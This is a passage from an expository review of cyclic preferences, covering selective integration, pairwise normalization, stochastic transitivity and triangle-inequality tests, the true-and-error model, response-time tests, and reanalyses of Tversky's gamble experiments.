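If Ψ is a real feature of a person, an experimenter who measures it with one set of gambles should also be able to predict that person's cycles over other gambles. Baillon and colleagues tried this, and the predictions failed. Until a measured function passes such a test, "one evaluator" remains mostly a way of describing the choices.

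Regret isn't a criterion in the sense used here, although a regretful person could also be said to have two concerns, making money and avoiding regret. A criterion ranks the options by itself, but the regret ticket A causes depends on which ticket the person turned down, as in the competitive choices that Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe. They warn that pricing each option can hide a real cycle, just as comparing options in pairs can distort a real ranking.

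Fishburn's theory allows a purer case, in which v forms a cycle among three guaranteed outcomes. Someone might prefer one painting to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, without comparing them state by state or attribute by attribute. Regret theory can't produce such a cycle among guaranteed sums of money, since a larger sum always beats a smaller one. By McGarvey's theorem, some set of hidden criteria would fit even the choices among paintings. Those criteria would be more than a redescription of the choices if someone could remove or change one of them without changing the others.

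## Selective integration and limited attention

Cycles can also come from the way an agent gathers information about its options. Many psychologists model decisions as sequential sampling, in which the chooser takes in evidence piece by piece, adds each piece to a running total for its option, and picks the option with the higher total. The process is noisy, so the same evidence can lead to different choices. For the three flats, the chooser could take in the attributes one at a time, starting with the prices, then the sizes, then the locations.

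There is good evidence that perceptual decisions involve adding up information over time. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* compared this strategy with relying on a single moment or on one extreme piece of evidence. Adding up fitted the choices of monkeys, humans and rats better.

If an agent simply adds up the evidence for each option, only noise can produce cycles, because each option's total is the same whatever it is compared with. A systematic cycle requires the weight of a piece of evidence to depend on the other option.

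### Giving less weight to the lower value

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, studied a process of this kind called selective integration. It repeats four steps for each attribute:

1. Take the two options' values on the attribute.
2. Multiply the lower value by w, a number below 1, and leave the higher value alone.
3. Add both values to the options' running totals.
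4. Add random noise to each total.

After the last attribute, the agent chooses the option with the larger total. The noise in step 4 is "late" noise because it enters after the agent has discarded part of the lower value. In the full model, the totals also leak, so older evidence counts for less.

Leaving out noise and leakage, flats A and B get these totals:

| Flat | Price | Size | Location | Total |
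|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × w | 2 × w | 3 | 3 + 3w |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 × w | 5 + w |

B leads A by 2 − 2w, which is positive for any w below 1. C leads B and A leads C by the same amount. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, as under majority rule, although it compares two totals and never counts wins. Unlike majority rule, it responds to the size of an advantage, so it would take flat C if C were nearly free.

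An option that scores higher on an attribute gets an extra advantage, because the other option loses part of its score there. If the higher value is x and the lower is y, the lower value is reduced to wy, so the higher-scoring option leads by x − wy. This exceeds the true difference, x − y, by (1 − w)y. B gets this extra advantage on price and size, and A gets it only on location.

Without noise or leakage, selective integration is therefore another skew-symmetric comparison, with the same structure as regret theory. Its function is Ψ(x, y) = x − wy when x is the higher value. For x > y > z, two small gaps together count for more than the large gap they make up:

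Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z) − Ψ(x, z) = (1 − w)y.

Regret aversion assumes the opposite, which is why the two theories predict opposite cycles.

### How discarding information can improve choices

If there is no noise, an agent that wants the option with the highest true total should never discard any information. With late noise, discarding information can help if it increases the better option's lead, because noise is less likely to reverse a larger lead. In both rows of the next table, the better option has a true total of 8 and the worse one has 7.

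| Better option | Worse option | Lead with nothing discarded | Lead with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | −0.5 |

Suppose late noise shifts the lead by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2. An agent that discards nothing chooses correctly 69 percent of the time in both rows. With w = 0.5, it chooses correctly 84 percent of the time in the first row and 40 percent in the second. Discarding therefore raises overall accuracy if more than about two-thirds of the choices are like the first.

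In many environments, an agent that discards losing values will still tend to choose the better option, since that option usually wins more of the comparisons. Tsetsos and colleagues simulated choices between two streams of 12 random values, with averages of 100 and 95. Without late noise, the agent did best by discarding none of the losing values. The more late noise they added, the more discarding helped. Noise in the values themselves had the reverse effect, because winning a comparison is then weaker evidence that an option is better.

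The advantage depends on what else the agent could do. If the agent doubled every value before adding them up, the lead would be 2 in both rows, and it would choose correctly 84 percent of the time without discarding anything. Tsetsos and colleagues accept that amplifying both inputs could work better, but assume that the brain's limited energy and computing capacity prevent it from amplifying them enough. The word "optimal" in their title depends on that assumption.

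### Choosing between streams of bars

In their first experiment, 28 people watched two streams of bars side by side, with a new pair every 0.4 seconds. After nine pairs, they chose the stream with the higher average and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In some trials, the two streams came from a set of three, A, B and C, built from the same bar heights in different orders. All three had the same average, but A was higher than B in six of the nine pairs, B was higher than C in six, and C was higher than A in six.

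Participants modestly favored A over B (61 percent of choices), B over C (63 percent) and C over A (62 percent). Someone who made each choice independently at these rates would form a cycle in about 29 percent of triples, barely more than the 25 percent expected from coin flips. But about 24 percent of triples would be cycles in the predicted direction and only 5 percent in the other.

Two further results count against majority rule. When every bar in one stream was slightly taller, participants tended to choose that stream even if it still lost most of the pairs, though they did better when it won most of them. They also favoured more variable streams, with accuracy 23 percentage points higher when the better stream was the more variable one. Selective integration predicts this preference. If one option scores 20 and 10 and another scores 15 and 15, selective integration puts the first ahead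 by 5 − 5w, while majority rule gives a tie.

Tsetsos and colleagues also fitted versions of majority rule that included noise, leakage and a minimum difference for a win to count. None of these was the best model for any participant in the first experiment. The best version of selective integration had late noise but no noise in the perceived heights.

The tendency to favour the frequent winner doesn't seem to come from haste. In a second experiment, with 17 people, it was about as strong when one pair of bars appeared per second. In a third, with 27 people, it was stronger with 12 pairs than with six, so having more information didn't make people discard less.

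The fourth experiment tested individuals for cycles. The bars now showed how two job candidates scored on intelligence, motivation and experience, and a coloured frame identified the attribute. Each of 21 participants had one set of three equally good candidates, and all but two saw every pair 162 times. Eleven participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that anyone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Ten of them cycled in the predicted direction. The participant with the clearest cycle chose A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 81 percent and C over A 82 percent. One participant cycled the other way, which the model doesn't predict, and Tsetsos and colleagues suggest that large differences swayed this person more than small ones.

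These results are strong evidence against a fixed ranking with occasional errors, but weaker evidence against shifting rankings, which can produce a cycle in which each option is chosen over the next up to two-thirds of the time. Only three participants significantly exceeded that limit.

Rankings could also have shifted because people gave more weight to whichever attribute they saw last, and the order was random. Tsetsos and colleagues simulated each participant with this recency effect but no selective discounting, and the simulated choices stayed close to 50 percent. Recency is therefore an unlikely cause, although other shifts in attention remain possible.

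If people discard information to protect their choices from late noise, those with more late noise should discard more. They did in all four experiments, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. Both estimates came from the same choices, so the fitting method could have created the correlation. However, simulated participants whose two values were unrelated showed almost no correlation (0.03). These results compare different people, so they don't establish that someone would discard less if their own late noise fell.

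### Later tests and a problem with the model

The most serious criticism came from the model's lead author. A single number, w, controls both the preference for frequent winners and the preference for variable streams, so people who show one strongly should also tend to show the other. Tsetsos (2017), in *The Dynamics of Selective Integration during Rapid Experiential Decisions*, reexamined the data from all 93 participants and found a correlation of 0.000 between the two preferences. The fitted model had predicted 0.32 and had also underestimated the preference for variable streams.

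A new experiment with 25 people used two-digit numbers instead of bars and replicated both preferences. Accuracy was 5 percentage points higher when the better stream won most of the pairs and 17 points higher when it was the more variable stream. The two preferences were again uncorrelated.

Tsetsos therefore proposed a version in which the two values inhibit each other. The larger value suppresses the smaller one more when the gap is wide, and low values suppress little. This version was the best model for 48 percent of the participants, compared with 28 percent for the original. A constant w is probably too simple, but the explanation of cycles largely holds because the new version still favours frequent winners.

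The preference for variable streams may not require a separate step that discounts the lower value. *A circuit mechanism for decision-making biases and NMDA receptor hypofunction* reproduced the preference in a simulated circuit where two groups of neurons accumulate evidence and inhibit each other.

Brain recordings support unequal weighting. In an experiment using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, people judged which of two streams of bars was higher or lower on average. Signals over the back of the brain changed more with the height of the bar that better fit the question in each pair than with the height of the other bar. Selective integration predicts this difference, though unequal weighting is only part of the explanation for cycles.

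The model has also done well on tasks other than choosing between two streams. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* examined how an option that people can't choose affects their choice between two others. Selective integration reproduced the effects, but a model that ignored the unavailable option couldn't. The amount of information people discarded again varied with their decision noise. The review *Selective Integration* describes the process as a limited window of attention that favours information consistent with the chooser's goal. On that account, the goal determines which value gets attention, so asking people to reject an option instead of accepting one can change their choice.

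### Dividing by the sum of the two values

Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, start from a different limit. A neuron can fire only so fast, so the brain can't represent every possible value on one absolute scale. Their model assumes that it represents each value relative to its rival instead. An option with value a on some attribute, compared with an option with value b, receives

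a / (a + b),

and the agent adds up these fractions across attributes.

Between flats A and B, B gets 2/3 for price, 3/5 for size and 1/4 for location, a total of about 1.52. A gets 1/3, 2/5 and 3/4, a total of about 1.48. B wins by 1/30, and C beats B and A beats C by the same margin. This is again the cycle that majority rule produces. Landry and Webb prove that when each of three options is best on one attribute, second on another and last on the third, their model can produce cycles only in that direction. With two attributes the model never cycles, because comparing the sums of fractions gives the same result as comparing the products of each option's two values.

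The formula also explains behaviour other than cycles. Many people would drive twenty minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 jacket. In the formula, the same $5 changes the fractions much more for the calculator. Job applicants gave more weight to job security when researchers split it into personal security and the stability of the firm. The model predicts both this effect and cycles because two small advantages produce more total contrast than one large advantage of the same combined size.

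The direct evidence for cycles is weaker. Landry and Webb asked 173 students to choose between holiday packages at Niagara Falls that differed in dining, touring and lodging, with a real package as a prize. Seventeen students cycled, 13 in the majority direction and 4 in the other. Students with consistent rankings would cycle as often if they erred in 11 percent of their choices. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. But errors could make one direction more likely than the other when many students share a ranking.

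Pairwise normalization has other support as a general model of choice. *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect* (Daviet and Webb) found that it predicted people's choices better than a standard additive model. The worm *C. elegans* also makes inconsistent choices, which *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* attributes to a similar process.

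The experiments with bars are harder to explain with pairwise normalization. It favours an option scoring 15 and 15 over one scoring 20 and 10, while participants favoured variable streams. The two models also respond differently when every score rises. Adding ten points to all the flats' scores increases B's lead over A from 2 − 2w to 12 − 12w under selective integration. Under pairwise normalization, the lead shrinks from 1/30 to 1/6,900, so a little noise would hide the cycle.

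### Eliminating options in stages

An agent can also save attention by making a shortlist. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study agents that eliminate options by one criterion and then choose among the rest by another, always applying the criteria in the same order.

Their example is a commuter with three routes to work. Route B has less traffic than route C, but the commuter can't easily compare the traffic on any other pair. Route C is the shortest and route B the longest. The commuter first rejects any route if another has less traffic, then takes the shortest one left. Given two routes at a time, the commuter chooses B over C because of traffic, and A over B and C over A because of length, which makes a cycle. With all three routes open, the commuter rejects C because B has less traffic, then takes A because it is shorter than B.

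This resembles Tversky's employer, who looks at experience only when intelligence scores are close. However, Manzini and Mariotti allow the criteria to be inconsistent, and if the second criterion can contain cycles, it can reproduce any set of choices between pairs. Their theory therefore makes predictions only when the agent also chooses from larger sets. For instance, an option that is chosen over each of the others in pairs must also be chosen when all are available.

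An agent can cycle even when its criteria are consistent, as in Au and Kawai's (2011) *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, where the first criterion is transitive and the second is a standard preference.

Elimination doesn't always produce a cycle where majority rule would. Suppose someone rejects a flat that is two points behind on one criterion and otherwise decides by a second criterion. They rank our three flats without a cycle, whichever two criteria they use and in whichever order. An experimenter who tested only options arranged like these flats could miss this kind of elimination.

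### One goal, many comparisons

The commuter's cycle does come from several criteria, traffic and length, though not from a vote. The people watching bars were only trying to find the stream with the higher average, and every bar measured the same thing. Their choices still tended towards the cycle that majority rule predicts. An agent can therefore behave as if several criteria were voting when it is only trying to estimate one quantity with noisy processing.

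Under the definition used here, each pair of bars counts as a criterion, since it ranks the streams consistently. But counting pairs as criteria makes the several-criteria explanation much less informative, as it did when we treated possible futures as criteria. We wouldn't say that someone watching nine pairs of bars has nine competing values. A cycle in the majority direction is better evidence that the agent compares its options piece by piece than that the pieces correspond to different things it wants.

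We also can't infer much about how often such cycles occur elsewhere from how often they occur in an experiment. Tsetsos and colleagues built their streams to be equally good and arranged them so that each would beat the next in a circle, which they regard as unusual. With w = 0.5, adding more than one point to one flat's score on a single attribute would end the cycle among the flats. An agent of this kind could therefore cycle reliably in a laboratory even if it made good choices nearly all the time.

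## Noise, shifting rankings and the tests that separate them from true cycles

People and animals often change their answer when they face the same choice again, so a cycle that appears once may not appear the next time. Such a cycle can come from noise around one ranking, from shifting rankings, or from a stable cyclic preference with occasional mistakes that break the pattern. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters offer each pair of options many times and look at how often the subject chooses each one.

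### The adviser and the meeting places

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. Jim starts to doubt the adviser's rationality, but the choices vary because the adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place.

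| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, with days in place of people. If Jim had asked about all three pairs on the same Monday, he would have received consistent answers. The adviser has only one criterion, distance, so someone who correctly inferred three rankings from the choices would still be wrong to conclude that the adviser wanted three different things.

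Another student, Bob, has an adviser who picks the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. No set of starting points could produce these choices, even though they seem more consistent than those of Jim's adviser. If Bob's adviser always picked the nearer place, the library would be nearer than the alumni centre on 10 percent of days, and the coffee shop would be nearer than the library on 10 percent. On all other days, which make up at least 80 percent, the alumni centre would be nearer than the coffee shop, so the adviser would have to pick it over the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time, rather than 70.

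### Hunger and other changes of state

An agent's condition can also change its ranking. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call the diner irrational. Such changes are harder to avoid in experiments with animals, because experimenters can't explain the options and have to let the animals learn by eating, which changes their hunger.

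Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this with starlings. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. During training they also met one of two inferior options, one of which left them with less food overall. Birds that had eaten less tended to favour the larger meal more strongly, as if the inferior option had distorted their judgement. When the experimenters gave extra food to make up the difference, they no longer detected this effect. In a separate experiment with no inferior option, changing the amount of food alone shifted the birds' preference.

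Each group had only six birds, and the experiments tested the effect of an added option, not cycles. They show that hunger can make an animal look inconsistent, but Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that it explains every reported case. Hunger may also affect how noisy choices are. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey that, when sated, produced several cycles among foods in a test with two choices per pair.

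Pooling the choices of different individuals can create a cycle, just as pooling choices from different days can. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* rules out this explanation for a cycle that worms showed among three odours. Pooling can also hide cycles, because a cycle and its reverse average to 50 percent on every pair. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. Four of them fit a mixture of rankings when their results were averaged across sets of questions, but none of the five fit one in most of the sets taken separately.

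### What choice rates can rule out

Weak stochastic transitivity requires an agent's majority choices to be transitive. An agent with one ranking always meets this condition if it errs in fewer than half of its choices on every pair, because its majority choices then match its ranking. A violation therefore rules out a single ranking with errors that infrequent, but it doesn't rule out shifting rankings, as the example of Jim's adviser shows.

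The triangle inequality tests for shifting rankings. It follows from counting how many steps of a cycle a ranking can agree with. Take the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A. A consistent ranking can agree with two of these steps but never all three. If the agent follows a randomly drawn ranking in each choice, the three rates are averages over those rankings, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

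Since P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C), this is the same as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The limit holds no matter how many rankings the agent has or how often it uses each one. If an agent follows each step of a three-step cycle more than two-thirds of the time, the three rates add up to more than 2, and no mixture of rankings can explain its choices.

This limit distinguishes between two ways an agent could use several criteria. If an agent choosing among the three flats consults price, size and location every time and follows the majority, it makes every choice in the cycle, so its rates sum to 3. If it draws one of the three criteria at random each time, two of the three favour each choice in the cycle, so it makes each one two-thirds of the time and the rates sum to exactly 2. Noise can hide the difference, since a majority-rule agent that errs in a share e of its choices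 has a sum of 3(1 − e), which is above 2 only if e is less than a third.

Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality are independent of each other, so an agent can pass either one and fail the other.

| Agent | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A over B and B over C, but flips a coin between A and C | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Passes | Fails (1.5) |
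| Jim's adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Passes (1) |
| Jim's adviser, with errors in a fifth of choices | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | Passes (0.8) |
| Stable cycle, with errors in a tenth of choices | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails (1.7) |

In the top row, any ranking the agent drew must place A above B and B above C, so the agent would never choose C over A. Si (2026) makes the same point in *Is Complexity the Problem?* with rates of 0.9 for choosing A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. A single ranking applied with errors can produce these rates if A and C are hard to compare, but no mixture of error-free rankings can.

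A failure of the triangle inequality is therefore limited evidence of inconsistent preferences, because errors alone can cause one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone with the single ranking A, B, C who errs in 5 percent of choices between neighbours and in 25 percent of choices between A and C. This person chooses A over B and B over C at a rate of 0.95, and A over C at a rate of 0.75. These rates break the inequality because 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1, even though the person's preferences are consistent.

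Such errors can't cause a false alarm when the majority choices form a cycle. An error rate below one-half moves a choice rate towards one-half, so if all three rates around the cycle are above one-half, errors have lowered each of them, and the sum would have been higher without errors. It is therefore hard to explain an agent that fails both tests by shifting rankings, provided its error rate on each pair is the same whichever ranking it is following.

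If the error rate also depends on the ranking, the limit is higher. Si gives an example with two people, each of whom has a consistent ranking and errs less than half the time. Together they choose A over B 65 percent of the time, B over C 65 percent and C over A 90 percent, which sums to 2.2. In such a mixture, each ranking contributes at most 1 for each of the two steps it agrees with and at most one-half for the step it opposes, so the sum cannot exceed 2.5. An agent that follows the cycle more than five-sixths of the time on every pair would exceed that limit, which would rule out these mixtures.

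### How many repetitions the tests need

Experimenters can only estimate the rates, and they need more data when the sum is near the limit. If an agent follows each step of a cycle 80 percent of the time, about a dozen repetitions of each pair are enough for the expected sum to exceed 2 by two standard errors, but at 70 percent it takes about 250.

Indifference is a further problem for weak stochastic transitivity. Someone who is indifferent among three options but must choose between each pair may in effect choose at random. With any odd number of repetitions, the majority choices will then form a cycle in a quarter of experiments. These majorities will usually be slim, so the experimenter needs a significance test that allows for this. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise researchers for testing each pair separately, which makes false positives more likely, and for looking at only one cycle,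 because transitivity is a claim about every set of three options.

For up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce a set of forced-choice rates exactly when the rates for every three options satisfy the triangle inequality. With six or more options, some sets of rates satisfy all these inequalities even though no mixture of rankings can produce them.

Counting cycles cannot replace these tests. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the person prefers 0 to 2, their preferences contain one cycle of three, but if they prefer 0 to 101 instead, there are 100 such cycles. In both cases, reversing that one preference would make the person perfectly consistent.

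### Why strong stochastic transitivity says little about cycles

Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition. If A is chosen over B and B over C at least half the time, the rate of choosing A over C must be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. This holds if each option has a position on one scale and the choice rate depends only on the two positions, because A and C are then at least as far apart as either neighbouring pair. But people with one consistent ranking can easily break the rule when some pairs are harder to compare than others.

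In an example attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the plain bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. Since the child always picks the bicycle with the bell over the one without, strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to always pick it over the pony too.

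He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that allows for this:

P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

Here u is the value of an option, d is a distance measuring how different the two options are, and F is an increasing function that turns the result into a choice rate. The two bicycles are very similar, so a small difference in value produces a clear choice, but the same difference has little effect on the choice between the bicycle and the pony because they are so different.

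He and Natenzon show that the same thing happens with rectangles in an experiment by Tversky and Russo. People picked the larger of two rectangles 85 percent of the time when the shapes were similar, but only 67 percent of the time when the shapes differed more, although the difference in area was the same. With a logistic F, the model fits these rates if its distance term is about two and a half times as large for the less similar pair.

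Female túngara frogs also violate strong stochastic transitivity when choosing between male calls. They chose call B over A in 63 percent of trials, A over C in 84 percent and B over C in 69 percent. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last rate to be at least 84 percent. The majority choices still give a consistent ranking of B, A, C.

He and Natenzon prove that their model fits a set of choice rates exactly when the rates satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. Apart from exact ties, this means that the rate at which A beats C must exceed the smaller of the other two rates. The frogs' choices meet this condition, since 69 percent is more than 63. Choices that violate it rule out this account of difficulty, but one ranking can still explain them if difficulty doesn't behave like a distance.

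Pooled data can fail the strong condition without anyone finding a choice difficult. In a snack experiment that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent. Four groups of people who never make mistakes could produce these rates:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
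| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

### Birnbaum's true-and-error model

Choice rates can also make cyclic preferences look consistent. Birnbaum imagines a group in which a third of the people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, another third have the reverse cycle, and the rest rank A first, B second and C third. The group chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each two-thirds of the time. These rates satisfy the weak and strong conditions and the triangle inequality, although two-thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

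The true-and-error model, which Birnbaum used to reanalyse Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, avoids this problem by using each person's whole pattern of answers. Each person chooses from each of the three pairs twice. The model assumes that each person has one true pattern throughout, which can be any of the six rankings or two cycles. It also assumes that each pair has its own error rate and that errors are independent.

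Error rates can be estimated from how often people change their answers when asked the same question twice. With an error rate of e, a person's two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a 10 percent error rate leads to changed answers 18 percent of the time. The model uses the error rates to estimate how many people have each true pattern. To test transitivity, Birnbaum sets the shares of the two cyclic patterns to zero and checks whether the model then fits significantly worse.

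A cycle is much stronger evidence of a cyclic preference when it repeats. Suppose the error rate is 10 percent on every pair. Someone with a cyclic preference then shows that cycle in one round with probability 0.9³, or 73 percent. Someone whose ranking differs from the cycle on one pair shows it with probability 0.1 × 0.9², or 8 percent. The cycle is thus nine times as likely to come from the person with the cyclic preference as from the person with the ranking. If the same cycle appears in two rounds, the ratio rises to 81 to one.

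The model can give the wrong result if people's rankings change between questions. Suppose Jim asks each question on a different, randomly chosen teaching day. Each answer independently follows the cycle with probability two-thirds, just as it would if the adviser had a stable cyclic preference and erred a third of the time. Because the model assumes a fixed pattern, it would classify the adviser's choices as a true cycle. Birnbaum cites simulations in which the method still worked when preferences changed between the two rounds, but a new ranking for every question is a more extreme case.

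Birnbaum objects to how Regenwetter and colleagues test the triangle inequality. Their statistical test assumes that answers to repeated questions are independent and have the same probabilities throughout, and Birnbaum cites evidence that people's answers violate these assumptions. The inequality itself doesn't require independence, but slow changes in someone's ranking can make the estimated rates less reliable than the test assumes.

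### What response times add

Choices alone may not distinguish true cycles from noise. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) compares an agent whose value for each option depends on the alternatives with an agent that gives each option a fixed value but chooses at random, with a penalty that depends on the probabilities it uses. Fosgerau and Rehbeck prove that the two can make identical choices, under a condition which implies that an option is never chosen less often when its own value rises. Their proof treats each set of options separately, so the penalty could differ from pair to pair, which gives the second agent a lot of freedom. They suggest using other evidence, such as decision times, to tell the two agents apart.

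Alós-Ferrer and colleagues developed a test of this kind, based on the finding that people decide faster when they have a clear preference. Their test extends the method in *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), which assumed transitive preferences. The new version replaces the difference between two utilities with a skew-symmetric comparison v(x, y), which measures the strength of the preference. Random noise raises or lowers this value on each occasion. The person chooses x if the resulting value is positive and y if it is negative, and decides faster the further it is from zero.

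Without response times, even a clear majority of choices can be misleading. Suppose the strength of a person's preference for x over y is close to +1 in 60 percent of cases and close to −2 in the other 40 percent. The person usually chooses x, but the average strength is about −0.2, so by this measure the person prefers y. Response times would reveal the mismatch, because the person would choose y less often but faster.

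The test concludes that someone prefers x to y if, for every time limit t, the person makes at least as many choices of x as of y within that limit. In symbols,

P(x over y) × Fₓ(t) ≥ P(y over x) × Fᵧ(t) for every t,

where Fₓ(t) is the share of the choices of x that take no longer than t, and Fᵧ(t) is the same share for y. If the condition holds for every step of a cycle, and strictly for at least one, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the preference itself is cyclic.

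The test can distinguish such a preference from shifting rankings even when every step stays below the two-thirds limit. Suppose someone switches between Condorcet's three rankings and values the options at 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst. A is worth one point more than B in two of the rankings and two points less in the third. The person chooses B less often but faster, so the test doesn't conclude that they prefer A. For any mixture of rankings with values like these, the average differences around a cycle add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

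When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments with lotteries, some cycles passed. Such a cycle is evidence against both shifting rankings and a single ranking with errors, but majority rule, regret or selective integration could still explain it. When a cycle doesn't pass, the result is inconclusive. The test always detects the true preference if the noise is symmetric, but may miss it with other kinds of noise.

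The test assumes that the noise averages zero and that the possible strengths form a range without gaps, but it doesn't assume that the noise has any particular shape. It also requires response time to depend on the strength of the preference in the same way whichever option the person chooses. Distraction is unlikely to produce a false cycle, since it usually makes people slower. Someone who hurried whenever they happened to favour x would be a harder case, because they would choose x quickly even if the preference was weak.

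## What experiments on people have found

Researchers have applied these tests to fairly few experiments, and have often drawn opposite conclusions from the same choices. Most experiments use gambles, which are easy to vary in small steps.

### Tversky's eight students

Tversky started with 18 Harvard undergraduates and the five gambles described earlier, which run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). In a preliminary session, each student chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight students who usually chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually chose e over a. A student who flipped a coin for every choice would meet these criteria about 16 percent of the time, so about three of 18 such students would be expected to qualify.

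The eight students came back for five weekly sessions and chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with irrelevant gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six students' majority choices formed cycles, all in the predicted direction. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 80 percent, c over d 95 percent and d over e every time, but chose e over a 75 percent of the time.

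Another interview answer matches this pattern closely. The student said he took the higher payoff when choosing between a and b because the difference between them was small, but took the higher probability when choosing between a and e because the difference was big. He didn't think this would make his preferences intransitive, though he wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

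The screening doesn't weaken the demonstration, because Tversky tested the students on new choices, but it means the experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are. Tversky gave a similar screening test to 36 other students with three sets of gambles. Thirteen students passed with the original set, but only six passed when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together. If all 36 had chosen at random, five or six would be expected to pass, so the pattern nearly vanished when the spacing changed.

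### Six verdicts on the same choices

Tversky concluded that five of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his significance test. He had used a standard reference distribution, which doesn't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities and the best-fitting choice rates lie on the boundary of the region they define. With a corrected test, only one student's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

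Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain the choices. Six students broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly. That student, whose rates appear above, also chose a over d 60 percent of the time. The student's rates for a over d, d over e and e over a add up to 2.35, above the limit of 2.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that more accurate versions of the corrected test find three significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity. It also describes a 2014 analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober that used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another.

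| Analysis of Tversky's data | Hypothesis tested | Students who violate it, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| More accurate version of the corrected test | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Mixture of rankings | 1 |
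| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | Mixture of rankings | 3 |

The verdicts differ so much partly because 20 repetitions leave a lot of uncertainty. Near the limit, the sum of three choice rates has a standard error of about 0.18. One student broke six triangle inequalities, but the largest sum was only 2.15, less than one standard error above the limit. Ranyard and colleagues point out that a transitive model and a cyclic one both fit well for five of the six students whose majority choices cycled. Failing to reject transitivity is therefore hardly evidence that those five students had transitive preferences.

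### Whether cycles are only as common as chance

Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people. In 12 of them, the choice rates fell outside what a mixture of rankings allows. Four of those violations were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone could produce about five significant violations in 107 data sets.

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted to 2007 dollars, one had gambles with equal expected values, and one had prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Only two of the 54 tests, one for each student on each set, showed a significant violation of transitivity. The researchers concluded that the literature as a whole contained little evidence of intransitive preferences.

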